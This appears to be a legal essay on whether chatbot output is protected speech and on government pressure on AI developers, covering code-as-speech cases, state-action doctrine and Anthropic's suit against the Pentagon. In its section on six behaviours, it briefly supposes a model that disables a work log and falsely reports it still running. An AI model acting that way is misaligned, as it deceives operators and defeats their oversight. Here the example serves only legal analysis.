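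FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* overstates the danger when it warns that if outputs had no protection, nothing would stop officials from dictating them. After *Sorrell*, a state that favored one political opinion would face a serious constitutional challenge even if the output were a commodity. But courts would resist far less if an official sought to remove a whole subject from a model without taking sides on it.

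### When code is speech

Judges have more experience with computer code, which can both explain an idea to a programmer and make a machine do something. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program without first getting an export license. The Ninth Circuit ruled that his human-readable source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to exchange and test ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. The Sixth Circuit went further in 2000 and compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

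The Second Circuit was more cautious in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that programmers speak to each other through code, but upheld a federal ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program did. It used intermediate scrutiny, which allows a restriction on speech if it serves an important purpose unrelated to the ideas expressed and isn't much broader than necessary.

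In February 2026 the Third Circuit revisited these cases and held that the First Amendment doesn't apply to purely functional code. Defense Distributed, a company that shares files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, had sued over a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents. The court noted that physical acts, such as kicking someone in the shins, can also communicate ideas. It rejected the comparison between code and sheet music because a written score can't carry out a task by itself.

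The judges told lower courts to consider what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls this a new five-factor test. The court added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. It did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because Defense Distributed had not explained clearly enough what they were. Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the ruling created a split among the appeals courts. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

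Suppose a nurse who manages a hospital's computers asks how a security flaw works, and the model answers with three paragraphs and a few lines of code. She reads the answer and learns from it, so it looks like speech under any of these decisions. If a criminal names a hospital and gets back a program that locks its records, he can use the program without reading it, so it is mostly a tool. But a security tester may want the same program so that she can study it, and a filter usually can't distinguish her request from the criminal's.

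The case for protection is weaker still when a model acts as an agent and runs the attack itself, because its commands go to a computer rather than a reader. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that under the federal hacking law, a person, not the AI agent, is the one accessing a computer. Techdirt observed that the hard part is determining which person that is.

### Instructions for crimes

A model can also help a criminal in plain English. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can't punish someone for advocating crime unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Judges have treated practical instructions differently from advocacy.

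In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man* when he murdered three people in Maryland. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding the murders, and the Fourth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment did not protect it from the suit. The publisher had made the unusual concession, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the publisher of a mushroom guide escaped liability after readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help plan murders looks much more like the mushroom publisher than like Paladin, even if its safeguards sometimes fail.

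Litigants are already disputing what an AI developer knew. A widow has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow argues that free speech is no defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

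The Supreme Court went further in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American activists planned to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the government had designated a terrorist organization, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court held 6–3 that Congress could prohibit this as material support for terrorism, even though the activists wanted to prevent violence. The decision covered only speech to designated foreign groups or in coordination with them, and the Court stressed that people could still advocate for those groups independently. It gives Congress considerable room to stop a developer from knowingly serving such a group, but it is much less relevant when an anonymous user asks a chemistry question.

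A government warning can change the developer's legal position even if it contains no threat. Once the agency has called about the hospital software, the developer can no longer say it didn't know the model wrote working attacks. That knowledge alone would probably not make it an accomplice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group from their platforms, even though they allegedly knew the group was using them. But a plaintiff would have a much stronger case if the agency identified an account that was planning an attack and the developer kept serving it. The developer's lawyers will notice this, so a bare statement of facts may put more pressure on the developer than the official intended.

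### Six behaviors

When the government restricts speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a rule no broader than necessary. The table applies these cases to six kinds of model behavior. It assumes that Congress or a state has authorized the order by law, since an official without legal authority would lose on that ground alone. Courts have not ruled on most of these behaviors in AI models, so the entries are predictions.

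| Behavior | How likely is protection? | Could a direct order stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Unlikely for detailed help to someone planning an attack; likely for general biology and history | Probably, if it covers specific dangerous assistance; probably not if it removes whole fields of biology |
| Working attack software | Unlikely for a program someone only has to run; likely for explanations and research | Probably, if it targets what the code does and leaves room for defensive work |
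| Deceiving or resisting operators | Unlikely for hidden actions such as disabling a log; likely for fiction and for values the developer chose | Probably for the actions; probably not if it dictates the model's values |
| Encouraging self-harm | Uncertain for direct encouragement of a person at risk; likely for general discussion | Possibly, especially for minors |
| False statements about real people | Unlikely if a plaintiff proves defamation; otherwise often protected | Possibly for a particular statement after a trial; almost certainly not for a whole model |
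| Political slant | Very likely | Almost certainly not, except for models the government buys for itself |

Biological weapons are the strongest case for an order, because the possible harm is so large. Even so, a 1999 federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the student does. To enforce a rule requiring developers to block certain answers, the government would not need to prove intent in the same way, since the rule would impose a safeguard and not a prison sentence. But the rule would still restrict what innocent researchers can read. In the closest precedent, a federal judge in 1979 blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court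 ruled on it.

Deception is a newer problem. Suppose an operator tells a model to keep a log of its work, and the model turns the log off and reports that it is still running. The false report consists of words, but the developer didn't choose them and the operator didn't want to be misled. Ordering the developer to prevent this would resemble a rule about faulty equipment. But if the model openly declines a task because its developer trained it to have certain principles, an official who orders the developer to remove the refusal is overruling a human choice. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke on the same panel as Barthold, thought the main difficulty was working out which parts of building a chatbot are expressive, and she expected that many are not.

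State courts have protected some speech about suicide and allowed prosecution for other speech. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept a ban on assisting it, which could cover words that gave a particular person the means. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. Under both decisions, there is little legal risk in a chatbot discussing suicide with a philosophy student. But chatbot output that tells a desperate user which method to choose tonight would probably be unprotected in either state, though prosecutors would struggle to find a person with the necessary intent.

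Intent is also the difficulty with false statements. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove that whoever defamed them knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A language model has no beliefs that a court can examine, so a plaintiff has to look for evidence of what people at the company knew. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and that the chatbot's own responses said so. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) highlights this unusual way to prove fault. Adams thought the theory sensational but would not dismiss it before Google had turned over evidence. It is strange to rely on the chatbot's account, because Starbuck's case depends on the chatbot having made things up about him.

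First Amendment protection is strongest for political slant. A state can't order a newspaper to praise the president, and the reasoning in *Moody* suggests that it can't order a chatbot to do so either. The government has more freedom as a customer, and the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" concerns the models that federal agencies buy.

Even when the government has a good reason to restrict a tool, it can write the restriction badly. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which edit photographs to make people appear undressed. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, despises the tools but thinks the law covers far too much and is unconstitutional.

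### Missouri and the presidential rankings

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after their chatbots, asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, allegedly put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies were deceiving consumers by presenting biased answers as facts. According to FIRE, his letter to OpenAI cited Trump's relocation of the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords and the president's Jewish relatives as proof that the ranking was objectively wrong. He demanded internal documents on how the companies shaped their chatbots' answers.

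Missouri has a real interest in preventing consumer fraud, and Bailey could investigate if OpenAI falsely advertised that ChatGPT had passed an independent accuracy test. But a ranking of presidents is a political opinion, and no consumer protection law can make it fraudulent to rank Trump last. Lakier explained in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that Bailey could enforce that law but could not use it to threaten companies over what their chatbots say about the president. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, considered the fraud theory so ridiculous that "calling a lawyer is almost a mistake."

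Bailey's stated reason looks like a pretext. His press release complained of "censorship targeted at our President," which is a political grievance rather than a consumer's loss. Platformer noted that he had not written to xAI, whose chatbot Grok was then calling itself MechaHitler. Bailey claimed to be worried about antisemitism, which makes that omission much more telling. Without that claim, it would prove little, because an official can't pursue every company at once. Kazaryan and Haek, of the research group The Future of Free Speech, pointed out that two years earlier Missouri had accused the Biden administration of using threats to make social media companies suppress disfavored views.

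Bailey never sued the companies over the rankings, according to FIRE. Douek doubted that officials who send such letters care much about winning in court, since the documents they collect can embarrass a company into changing its policies. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or didn't respond.

### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

Later in 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, confronted a Google executive at a Senate hearing over defamatory stories that Gemma, a Google model that developers can download and adapt, had invented about her and a conservative activist. When the executive explained that language models sometimes generate false information, she answered, "Well, then you need to shut it down." The next day Google disabled consumer access to the model, according to Mchangama's *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots*. Google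 said it had never meant Gemma as a consumer tool and left it available to developers.

Blackburn had a much better complaint than Bailey. A false story that someone committed a crime can ruin their reputation, and the First Amendment doesn't protect a company that knowingly publishes one. A request to correct the stories about her, or to stop the model from inventing crimes by real people, would have addressed that harm. But she also complained about political slant, accusing Google's AI systems of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Her motives look mixed, and a court would have to decide how much each one drove her demand.

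Senator Blackburn's demand is harder to excuse because she wanted Gemma shut down. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), officials had used a state law to close a Minneapolis newspaper that accused them of protecting gangsters. Some of the accusations may have been defamatory, but the Supreme Court struck the law down because the state had suppressed future issues as well as punishing past ones. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an official act that blocks speech before publication, is unconstitutional. An order to shut down Gemma would similarly have stopped it from answering everyone's questions because of a few false answers. Blackburn issued no order, and whether one senator's demand amounts to a threat is a separate question, but a law imposing what she demanded would almost certainly have been struck down.

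### Letters about children

Officials have a stronger legal position when they write about children. In August 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies. They warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." In December, dozens of them wrote again, partly about chatbots that encourage users' delusions, and asked for more safety testing and outside audits.

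The August letter was more openly threatening than anything Maria Vullo wrote to the insurers, but attorneys general can lawfully threaten to enforce valid laws against conduct those laws cover. States have long been able to stop businesses from selling sexual material to children, even when adults have a right to buy it. The attorneys general came from both parties, wrote to many competing companies, and were responding to documents that Meta had confirmed were genuine. All of this suggests that child safety was their real reason for writing.

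Officials could still ask for too much. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let the state create a new category of unprotected speech just for children. A demand that chatbots never discuss suicide or sex with teenagers would prevent a 16-year-old from getting advice on how to help a suicidal friend. If a company can't tell which users are teenagers, it may apply the restriction to everyone, as happened to adult readers in Rhode Island. A request to stop romantic role-play with users the company knows to be children would be much easier to defend.

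Legislation can draw these lines more openly than a letter can. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, California passed a law in October 2025 requiring chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexually explicit content they show minors. A company can challenge such a law in court. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, took another formal route by suing OpenAI. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to copy the suit and legislators to learn from it.

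In a July 2018 letter, New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action against Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing printable gun files for state residents, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). The state then passed the statute that the Third Circuit considered in 2026. The danger was plausible from the start, but the statute specified which files the company could not distribute and gave the court a text to examine.

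A judge could look at the hospital warning in the same way. If the agency sends the prompts and attack code to every developer whose model has the flaw and asks for a filter that blocks the technique, its request closely fits the danger. But the agency might also ask them to stop their models from summarizing a researcher's published report on the hospital software. The report might help an attacker, but if it also criticizes the agency for ignoring the flaw for a year, the developers would have good reason to ask whether the agency wanted to prevent attacks or suppress criticism.

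## When a developer's decision counts as the government's

If the developers agree and their models stop summarizing the security researcher's report, she could sue the officials for coercing the companies. She could also argue that the refusals are state action, meaning the law should treat the companies' decision as the government's own. Judges sometimes conflate these two claims, partly because a threat can help prove either one.

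### The official or the company

The defendant in a coercion claim is the official. In an example from Communications of the ACM, a journalist can sue a police officer for getting a bookstore to drop a book, even though a clerk removed it. The officer's pressure is a government act, so the journalist doesn't have to show that the store was acting for the state. If she wins, a judge can order the officer to stop. In *Backpage*, the Seventh Circuit barred Sheriff Dart from threatening the card companies, but it did not make them take Backpage's business again.

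A state-action claim concerns the company's own decision. The plaintiff can sue the company or the officials she holds responsible for that decision. If she wins against the company, a judge could order it to reverse the decision. For an AI developer, that might mean a court order about what its model must answer. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in a case about Twitter that holding Twitter liable for its moderation would likely violate its First Amendment rights.

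Damages are harder to win from a company that worked with federal officials than from one that worked with state officials. A federal statute allows damages suits against state officials and private parties who act jointly with them, but it doesn't cover federal action. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to allow a similar constitutional claim against a private corporation working for the federal government. A developer that cooperates with a federal agency therefore faces more risk from an injunction than from damages.

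A company that gave in to a government threat could, in theory, be sued for doing what it was threatened into doing. The Ninth Circuit decided a similar case in 1999. A man had sued a private hospital that refused to hire him because he wouldn't provide his Social Security number, which federal law required the hospital to collect. The court held that the legal requirement alone did not make the hospital liable, and that the man needed something more, such as a conspiracy between the hospital and officials. On that reasoning, the researcher would usually do better to sue whoever made the threat.

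### The tests for state action

Most arguments about state action start with *Blum v. Yaretsky*, which the Supreme Court decided 7–2 in 1982. Medicaid patients sued New York officials, complaining that private nursing homes had transferred them, without notice or a hearing, to facilities offering less care. The state paid for much of their care, regulated the homes and required a form for each transfer decision, but doctors made the decisions using medical standards the state had not written.

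Under the Supreme Court's *Blum v. Yaretsky* opinion, a state is responsible for a private decision only if it used "coercive power" or gave "such significant encouragement, either overt or covert," that the law must treat the choice as the state's. A state isn't responsible just because it approved of a company's decision or went along with it.

Coercive power, or compulsion, covers threats that can also support a claim against the official. In a 1987 Ninth Circuit case, *Carlin Communications v. Mountain States Telephone*, a deputy county attorney threatened to prosecute a phone company unless it dropped a sexually explicit recorded-message service. The court ruled that the company's decision to cut off the service was state action, but that the company could exclude such messages later if it decided to do so independently. Similarly, a developer that installed a filter under threat could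 keep it after the threat ended if it did so because its engineers thought the filter worked.

Significant encouragement is harder to define, since officials encourage companies all the time. The Fifth Circuit's clearest example is *Roberts v. Louisiana Downs* (1984), in which a racetrack refused a man stalls for his horses. The track paid the employee who assigned stalls, but state law had created his job, and state officials at the track could override management's decisions. The court treated the refusal as the state's, but made clear that this did not apply to everything else the track did.

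Joint action means that a company and officials carried something out together. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982), a fuel supplier claiming an unpaid debt used a Virginia procedure to have the sheriff freeze a customer's property before trial. The Supreme Court held that the supplier had acted jointly with the state. Working closely with the police is not always enough. PG&E, a California utility, investigated drug use at a plant with a government narcotics task force, then barred an employee from the site. The Ninth Circuit found no joint action because the task force had shared information but had not taken part in the decision to exclude him.

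A private company can also become a state actor by performing a public function, but only one that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed. The classic case is *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), in which a company that owned an entire town tried to stop a Jehovah's Witness from handing out literature on its sidewalk. This argument rarely works now, as *Halleck*, the case about Manhattan's public-access channels, shows. Releasing software and testing it for weaknesses have never been exclusively government functions, so an AI developer is unlikely to qualify as a state actor under this test.

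### California flags a tweet

In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied these tests to an arrangement that many AI companies would recognize. Twitter had built a portal that let selected government agencies and civil society groups report posts for faster review. Election officials in at least 38 states had access. In November 2020 Rogan O'Handley, a lawyer and political commentator, tweeted that every California ballot should be audited and that election fraud was rampant. A state office that monitored election misinformation reported the tweet through the portal as disinformation. Twitter labeled the tweet, limited its reach and gave O'Handley a strike. It suspended him after four more strikes for later posts.

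O'Handley sued Twitter and California's secretary of state, Shirley Weber, and lost against both. The judges held that Twitter was not a state actor because it had enforced a policy it wrote itself. They rejected the argument that the state and Twitter were partners, comparing their relationship to the one between PG&E and the task force. Weber's office was part of the government, and the court accepted that O'Handley had standing to sue her, but the claim failed because her office had only made a request that Twitter was free to refuse. The office had not threatened Twitter or offered it anything, and it had no power to punish the company.

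O'Handley's best evidence was the office's boast that platforms had removed 98 percent of the nearly 300 posts it reported. The judges thought this showed only that the companies and the state had similar aims. The figure could also mean that Twitter's moderators had stopped checking California's reports, but O'Handley offered no facts to suggest that, and his tweet plausibly broke an existing Twitter rule. The Ninth Circuit later relied on the decision to reject similar claims by Judicial Watch, a conservative group, over a video that YouTube removed after a message from the same office.

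### The FBI, the CDC and the Fifth Circuit

Seven months after *O'Handley*, the Fifth Circuit took a much broader view of coercion in *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023). Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users had sued federal officials over their dealings with platforms about Covid and elections. The court found that the White House had probably coerced the platforms through angry, repeated demands and talk of new regulation. It found the FBI's polite requests coercive too, partly because the bureau has law enforcement powers and partly because platforms took down material when asked.

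The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had no such powers and made no threats. The court still ruled that the CDC had significantly encouraged the platforms, which the court defined as exercising "active, meaningful control" over a private decision. Platforms had asked the CDC whether particular claims about Covid were true, discussed their draft policies with it and changed their rules after meetings. One asked the agency to proofread its warning labels. Another said it could remove some claims "as soon as the CDC debunks them," but not before.

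*Missouri v. Biden* (2023), a Knight Institute essay on the ruling, objects that the platforms wanted this advice and had a First Amendment right to seek it. It warns that a broad state-action rule could deter companies from asking, and argues that courts should therefore focus on whether officials coerced anyone. This is a strong objection to the CDC ruling, because a platform that asks doctors about a vaccine and then follows its own policy has made its own decision, even if it trusts the doctors completely. But a coercion test would miss a company that willingly lets officials decide each case, the gap that Keller warned about in her Knight Institute essay. She also thinks the CDC ruling shows how hard the encouragement standard is to apply.

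The Fifth Circuit left room for officials to share information about threats. It lifted the trial judge's injunction against State Department officials, who had taught platforms about the "tools and techniques" of foreign actors without flagging particular posts or suggesting new policies. It also struck out nine of the injunction's ten prohibitions, noting that officials don't generally violate the First Amendment merely by following up with a company or asking it to watch for certain posts.

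In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about coercion and encouragement is not binding precedent. Other judges can still find it persuasive, and older decisions it relied on, including the racetrack case, remain good law in that circuit. Dorf on Law's *The Hidden Merits Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) suggests that the justices' criticism of the Fifth Circuit's fact-finding could also be read as a view on whether the officials broke the law. According to Free Speech Center's *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Justice Department settled the case in 2026 with a consent decree that permanently barred the agencies involved from coercing social media companies to remove content. The decree binds the parties but doesn't set a precedent for other cases.

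The Ninth Circuit kept to its narrower approach in *Children's Health Defense v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). An anti-vaccine group sued Meta itself after Facebook put warnings on its posts and disabled its donation button. The group pointed to letters from members of Congress and to the CDC's concern about vaccine misinformation. The majority ruled that none of this amounted to a federal rule that Meta had to follow, and that Meta had applied its own policy. Children's Health Defense's *Petition* (2025) argued that the Fifth and Ninth Circuits "squarely conflict," but the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

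If Lakier is right about *Vullo*, officials can no longer rely on the Ninth Circuit's suggestion that pressure must "overwhelm" a company. But nobody in *Vullo* claimed that the insurers had become part of the government. A court could therefore hold an official liable for a fairly mild threat and still treat the company's response as private.

### Working alongside an AI developer

In a red-team exercise, testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. If agency and company staff run one together, they are acting jointly while they test. But testing doesn't take anything away from the researcher or users, so a court would have to look at the decision that harmed them, such as the company's decision a week later to add a filter. If the company's engineers saw the results and chose the filter themselves, the PG&E case suggests the choice was private, even if they would never have found the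 weakness alone. The result could change if the company needed approval from the agency's testers to add the filter.

A developer might also adopt an agency's risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or should stay unreleased. Suppose the agency recommends against general release of any model that can attack hospital software without expert help, and the developer copies that recommendation into its safety policy. Under *O'Handley*, the policy counts as the developer's own. The Fifth Circuit might be more suspicious, since it treated platforms' changes to their rules on hacked material, made at the FBI's request, as evidence against the bureau. Keller points out that platforms' supposedly voluntary rules often result from years of government pressure.

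Copying a government threshold should not be enough to make a developer's decision state action. Companies often adopt public standards, and treating each adoption as state action would discourage them from using good ones. It matters much more who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the developer runs the tests and weighs the results, it is in much the same position as the doctors in *Blum*. If it has agreed to withhold any model that the agency labels dangerous, the agency is making the decision, and the developer looks more like the platform that was waiting for the CDC.

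An official who works inside the company raises the same problem as the racetrack in *Roberts*. The agency might station an engineer at the developer's office to read test reports, attend safety meetings and explain what attackers are doing. Her influence alone, however great, would not make the company's decisions the government's. But if she can veto a release or order the staff to close an account, a court would have good reason to follow *Roberts* and treat those particular decisions as the government's. A formal veto may not be necessary if managers have never gone ahead over her objection. Judges would want evidence of what happened when she and the managers disagreed.

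A developer's decision is most likely to count as the government's when officials approve customers one at a time, and it often will. In the GPT-5.6 preview, the administration approved the customers who got early access. If a developer proposes 20 hospitals and officials don't object, the officials may have only acquiesced, which *Blum* allows. But if officials strike a hospital from the list and the developer then refuses it access, the officials have made the decision that harmed the hospital. That would be true even if the developer welcomed the arrangement, because significant encouragement doesn't require a threat.

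If the rejection is state action, the Constitution applies to it, but the hospital could still lose if officials had a lawful reason, such as its history of leaking passwords. The hospital would have a much better case if officials had rejected it because its director criticized the president. The First Amendment bars the government from turning away a customer for that reason, even through a private developer, though it would allow a developer to do so on its own.

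### Searching users' chats

Officials may also want to know who has been using a dangerous technique. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read private messages. It doesn't restrict a company's searches unless the company is acting as the government's agent. If a search violates a defendant's Fourth Amendment rights, the usual remedy is to ask a judge to exclude the evidence from the criminal trial.

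A private company's search can count as the government's even if officials did not require it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed private railroads to test workers for drugs and alcohol in certain situations. The Supreme Court treated these optional tests as the government's because the rules overrode conflicting state laws and union contracts, and because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests done and the results shared.

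Judge Daniel Collins used this reasoning in his dissent in the Meta case. He would have let Children's Health Defense seek an injunction, and he denied that the Constitution gives Meta a right to join forces with officials in silencing chosen speakers (Daily Journal, *9th Circuit splits on Meta's free speech obligations*, 2024). His colleagues did not join him, and *Skinner* fits searches better than speech. But a statute that protected AI developers from privacy suits if they scanned chats and sent the results to an agency would look much like the railroad rules.

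The closest cases concern child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online companies to report such material when they find it, but expressly does not require them to look for it. Many companies look anyway, by comparing users' files with digital fingerprints of known images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit applied much the same tests as in other state-action cases to decide whether this scanning made Google a government agent. It found that the government had not compelled Google, which chose to scan, and that scanning was not a public function, since private parties have long investigated crimes. Other appeals courts have also refused to treat companies as agents just because they must report what they find.

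*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) reached the opposite conclusion about a different organization. AOL's software had matched one image attached to Walter Ackerman's email, and the company forwarded the message to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An analyst there searched further than AOL had, opening the email and looking at all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that the center was a governmental entity because Congress had given it special law enforcement duties and powers, and that it would count as a government agent even if it were private. The ruling did not free Ackerman, because the courts later allowed the evidence, finding that the investigators had acted in good faith.

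An AI developer could run into the same problem if its software flags a chat and forwards it before any employee has read it. Appeals courts disagree about whether an officer may open a file without a warrant when only a computer has matched it. The Sixth Circuit allowed it in *Miller* because a fingerprint match made it almost certain what the officer would see, but the Ninth Circuit did not allow it in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). A classifier that flags a conversation about hospital software is much less reliable than a fingerprint match, since the user may be a nurse, a novelist or a security tester. Even under *Miller*, an agent would therefore have a weaker argument for opening the chat without a warrant.

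Whether a developer becomes a government agent depends largely on why it searched and how involved officials were. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help law enforcement or had its own purpose. In 1981 it ruled against the government over an airline employee's search of a suspicious overnight case, because drug agents had paid him for earlier tips and he hoped for another reward. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), it ruled that Yahoo had acted privately in investigating users who were buying child sexual abuse material. Yahoo shared its findings with the FBI, but it had its own reasons to get those users off its service.

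Suppose the agency gives the developer the prompts that produced the hospital attacks. If the developer searches its records to see how often the technique worked, closes the accounts responsible and then reports a planned attack, it has an obvious purpose of its own. Its argument that it acted for that purpose is weaker if the agency chooses the search terms, asks for every match and expects new results each week. If an investigator names one user and asks for everything he has typed, a court would probably treat the developer as the government's agent, because it would be gathering evidence for the government and doing little safety work of its own.

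The user would also have to show that he reasonably expected the chats to be private. The Sixth Circuit recognized such an expectation for email in 2010, and people often tell a chatbot things they would put in an email to a doctor or a lawyer. Prosecutors could answer that the developer's terms warned him that staff might review his conversations. But a warning that employees may check for abuse is different from permission for the FBI to read the chats. An investigator who already has a name and a reason for suspicion can ask a judge for a warrant.

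## Punishing a developer that refuses or objects

A developer can turn down a government request and tell the public why. Suppose the agency asks for the hospital filter, and the developer replies in a blog post that the filter would block honest security testers and that officials have exaggerated the danger. A week later, another department cancels the company's contract to run a benefits hotline. Nobody threatened the developer first, so it would struggle to prove coercion. It would instead claim retaliation, meaning that officials punished it for constitutionally protected speech.

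An official coerces a company by threatening to penalize it unless it changes what it does, and retaliates by penalizing it for what it has already said. The same events can support both claims, for example when an official threatens a company, the company publicly refuses, and the official then carries out the threat.

Retaliation law also covers benefits that the government had no duty to provide. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county board ended its contract with a trash hauler who had often criticized it. The Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment can protect a contractor from losing work for criticizing the government, even if the government could have ended the contract for almost any other reason.

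Anthropic relied on the same principle when it sued the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, in March 2026. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government punished the company for its speech or for refusing a contract term.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the events, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can choose and attack a target without a human decision. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility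 clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million.

That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

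The two sides also argued in public. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth dismissed "utopian idealism" and ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. Amodei published an essay that month calling for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February.

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 to deliver his ultimatum, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." The company had until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would either apply the supply-chain-risk label and cut it off from other agencies too, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national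 security.

On February 26, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to apply the label and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, that ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

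Hegseth signed the formal papers on March 3 under two statutes. The first, from 2010, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems if "an adversary" might sabotage them. The second, from 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to its use. As Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains, Anthropic therefore had to file two cases. It filed both on March 9.

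On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the label under the 2010 law. On August 27, she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, finding the important facts clear enough to decide them without a trial.

### How Lin found retaliation

Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a plaintiff must prove that it engaged in activity the First Amendment protects, that the government's response was severe enough to discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response. If the plaintiff proves all three, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it lawfully could have.

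Lin readily found the first requirement met, because the use of AI in war and surveillance is a matter of public concern and Amodei had discussed it openly. The government didn't dispute the second. Anthropic expected the orders to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner had already switched to a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Trade groups and AI employees also described a wider chilling effect in their briefs.

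The third requirement depended on what officials had written and when. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "arrogance," "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology." He and Trump published their orders the day after Amodei's statement and before the Pentagon had made any formal finding. Lin took the timing as a sign that they wanted to make an example of the company.

Michael's March 2 memo, the only analysis behind the label, is better evidence of retaliation than the insults. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." That was part of the Pentagon's written reasoning for its decision, while officials' rude comments online often have little to do with what they decide.

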